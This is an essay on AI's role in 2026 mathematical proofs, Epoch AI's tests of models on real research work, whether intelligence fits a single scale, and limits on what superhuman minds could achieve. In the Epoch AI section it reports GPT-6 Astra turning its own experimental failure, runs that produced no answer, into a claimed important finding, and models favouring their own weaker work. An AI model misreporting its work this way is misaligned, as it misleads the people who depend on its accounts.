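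In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Mathematicians had previously proved this for 41.6%, and it had taken them more than 40 years to get there from the one third that Norman Levinson reached in 1974.

Alpöge then worked on the problem with Claude, and on 20 November he announced a proof. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarises his timeline, which begins with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends on 16 November. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still for a solution around 2035.

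The proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that four checks of the code, one using a separately written checking program, found no errors. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

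### Who had the ideas?

Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He saw how two ideas could work together in a simpler setting and guided the work towards the corresponding case for prime numbers. He writes that after that, "Claude far outpaced me."

His main example of Claude's contribution concerns an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at every point of interest, there can be at most

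d / m

such points, so more repetition gives a tighter limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated one by applying a certain transformation again and again in a chain, with each link acting as one repetition. Claude suggested a chain of √X links for primes up to X, which is 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

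The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge's part was essential and that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. Claude's failure in August fits this view, but it is weak evidence because it was a single attempt and the later work also built on newer results. To separate the two contributions, researchers would have to test the same model with other mathematicians and on its own.

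It is less clear what part people played in another major proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) notes that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, which makes it harder to tell who chose the approach.

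Marcus also complains that the Riemann proof is inelegant and has produced no new techniques or concepts that he has heard of. He wrote this two days after the announcement, which was too early to judge. By 25 November there was a 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

He has a stronger case on understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's own 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, still rests on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Much as other people spent decades proving results that Ramanujan left, others still have to explain Alpöge and Claude's proof.

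These proofs are good evidence of creative problem-solving, because the best mathematicians had failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years and the solution needed ideas that nobody had put together. They show that people and machines together can do what the best people couldn't do alone. They are weaker evidence that a machine by itself now surpasses every mathematician.

Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky agree that the Riemann proof was possible because proofs can be checked, but they disagree about how many other important problems can be. Marcus stresses that a computer can check a proof, while most work in medicine or business has no such check. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI.

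### Below the standard at Epoch AI

Three days before Alpöge's announcement, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

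*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes two such failures from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, produced a cluttered chart although it had many good examples to follow.

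A model can meet 82% of a task's requirements on average and still not do any task well enough. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 2% of the time.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks also makes the result look slightly worse than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failures on the rest. AI agents also fall short on other paid work, though the gap is shrinking. In July 2026 the best agent completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% when the test began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

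Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. Writing a proof is an extreme case of a clearly defined task, because the result is either valid or not. Research plans have no such test, and people learn to recognise good ones partly by working with colleagues.

### Is intelligence a single line?

An AI system might be able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis but be unable to plan a simple experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no good answer to whether such a system is above or below human level. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments. Measuring general intelligence with one number requires listing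 the goals and deciding how much each counts, and there are many equally reasonable ways to do so.

Suppose a machine scores 100 for proofs and 40 for planning research, and a human professional scores 60 and 70. If both skills count equally, the machine has the higher average, 70 to 65. If planning counts twice as much as proofs, the same scores put the professional ahead, 67 to 60.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't go together as people expect them to in humans. An image classifier can recognise thousands of kinds of object and still misread a picture altered in a way no human would notice. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are unintelligent. On their view, a system can make an absurd mistake and still be intelligent, or produce a brilliant result without being capable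 in general.

IQ tests are an example of the second mistake. People who do well on them tend to do well on other mental tasks, but a machine that does well may have only the skills the test measures.

Their case is weaker when they suggest, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, that humans may not have a unified general intelligence either. Human abilities are clearly related, since the general factor, g, typically accounts for about half the variance in test scores. A single number may also summarise AI models fairly well when they resemble one another. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, though this hides differences in particular skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

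Some comparisons are possible even without a single scale. If a machine were better than people at every task, it would rank higher however we weighted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines work differently. That is a reasonable guess about the near future, but the difference in design doesn't guarantee it. A machine can also make up for a weakness by using another program, much as people use calculators.

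### How much more could a mind beyond Einstein achieve?

Albert Einstein's brain was ordinary in size and had the usual human design, yet on Lev Landau's scale he had contributed about three times as much to physics as Niels Bohr or Werner Heisenberg, and at least 30 times as much as Landau himself. If small physical differences between brains can lead to such large differences in achievement, a mind slightly better than Einstein's might achieve far more than he did. We have no reason to think these gains stop at the level of the most able person born so far.

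Shockley's eight hurdles show how this could happen. Someone 10% better than Einstein at each would produce 2.1 times as much (1.1⁸). But the possible gain depends on how far the best scientists are from perfection. If they cleared each hurdle half the time, a perfect scientist would produce 256 times as much. If they already cleared each one 90% of the time, a perfect scientist would produce only 2.3 times as much.

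Scientific credit also exaggerates the effect of small differences in ability, because it goes mainly to whoever is first. Isaac Newton developed calculus in the 1660s, and Gottfried Leibniz did so independently about ten years later. Without Newton, mathematicians would still have had calculus, but later. A machine more capable than any person might similarly speed up many discoveries without leading to any that people would never have made on their own.

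The main objection to expecting large gains is that thinking is only part of the work. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time in a research project, and a machine thinks s times as fast as a person. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If experiments take up half the time spent on research, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the speed of research, and if they take up a tenth, the limit is a tenfold speedup. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists didn't detect them until 2015, because they first had to build instruments sensitive enough.

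A more capable mind may also need fewer experiments. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 without any new measurements of Mercury. Physicists had had the data they needed for 56 years but lacked the right idea. A better mind may well be able to make other discoveries from data that scientists already have.

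Greater intelligence, however, helps little with some problems. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If those errors double every two days, extending useful forecasts by 20 days would require measurements about 1,000 times as accurate, however intelligent the forecaster. Luck similarly limits achievement when the outcome depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

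Greater intelligence will therefore probably help much more in some fields than in others. Mathematics needs no laboratory and computers can check the results, so the proofs of 2026 come from the field where extra intelligence should help most. They are a poor guide to how fast a machine could develop a drug, which still has to go through trials in patients.

Machines could achieve more than any person even if no machine thought better than the best human. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas there was only one von Neumann. But copies tend to share blind spots, so they are less useful than the same number of different people. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra, for example, might well have accepted the first one's faulty experiment.
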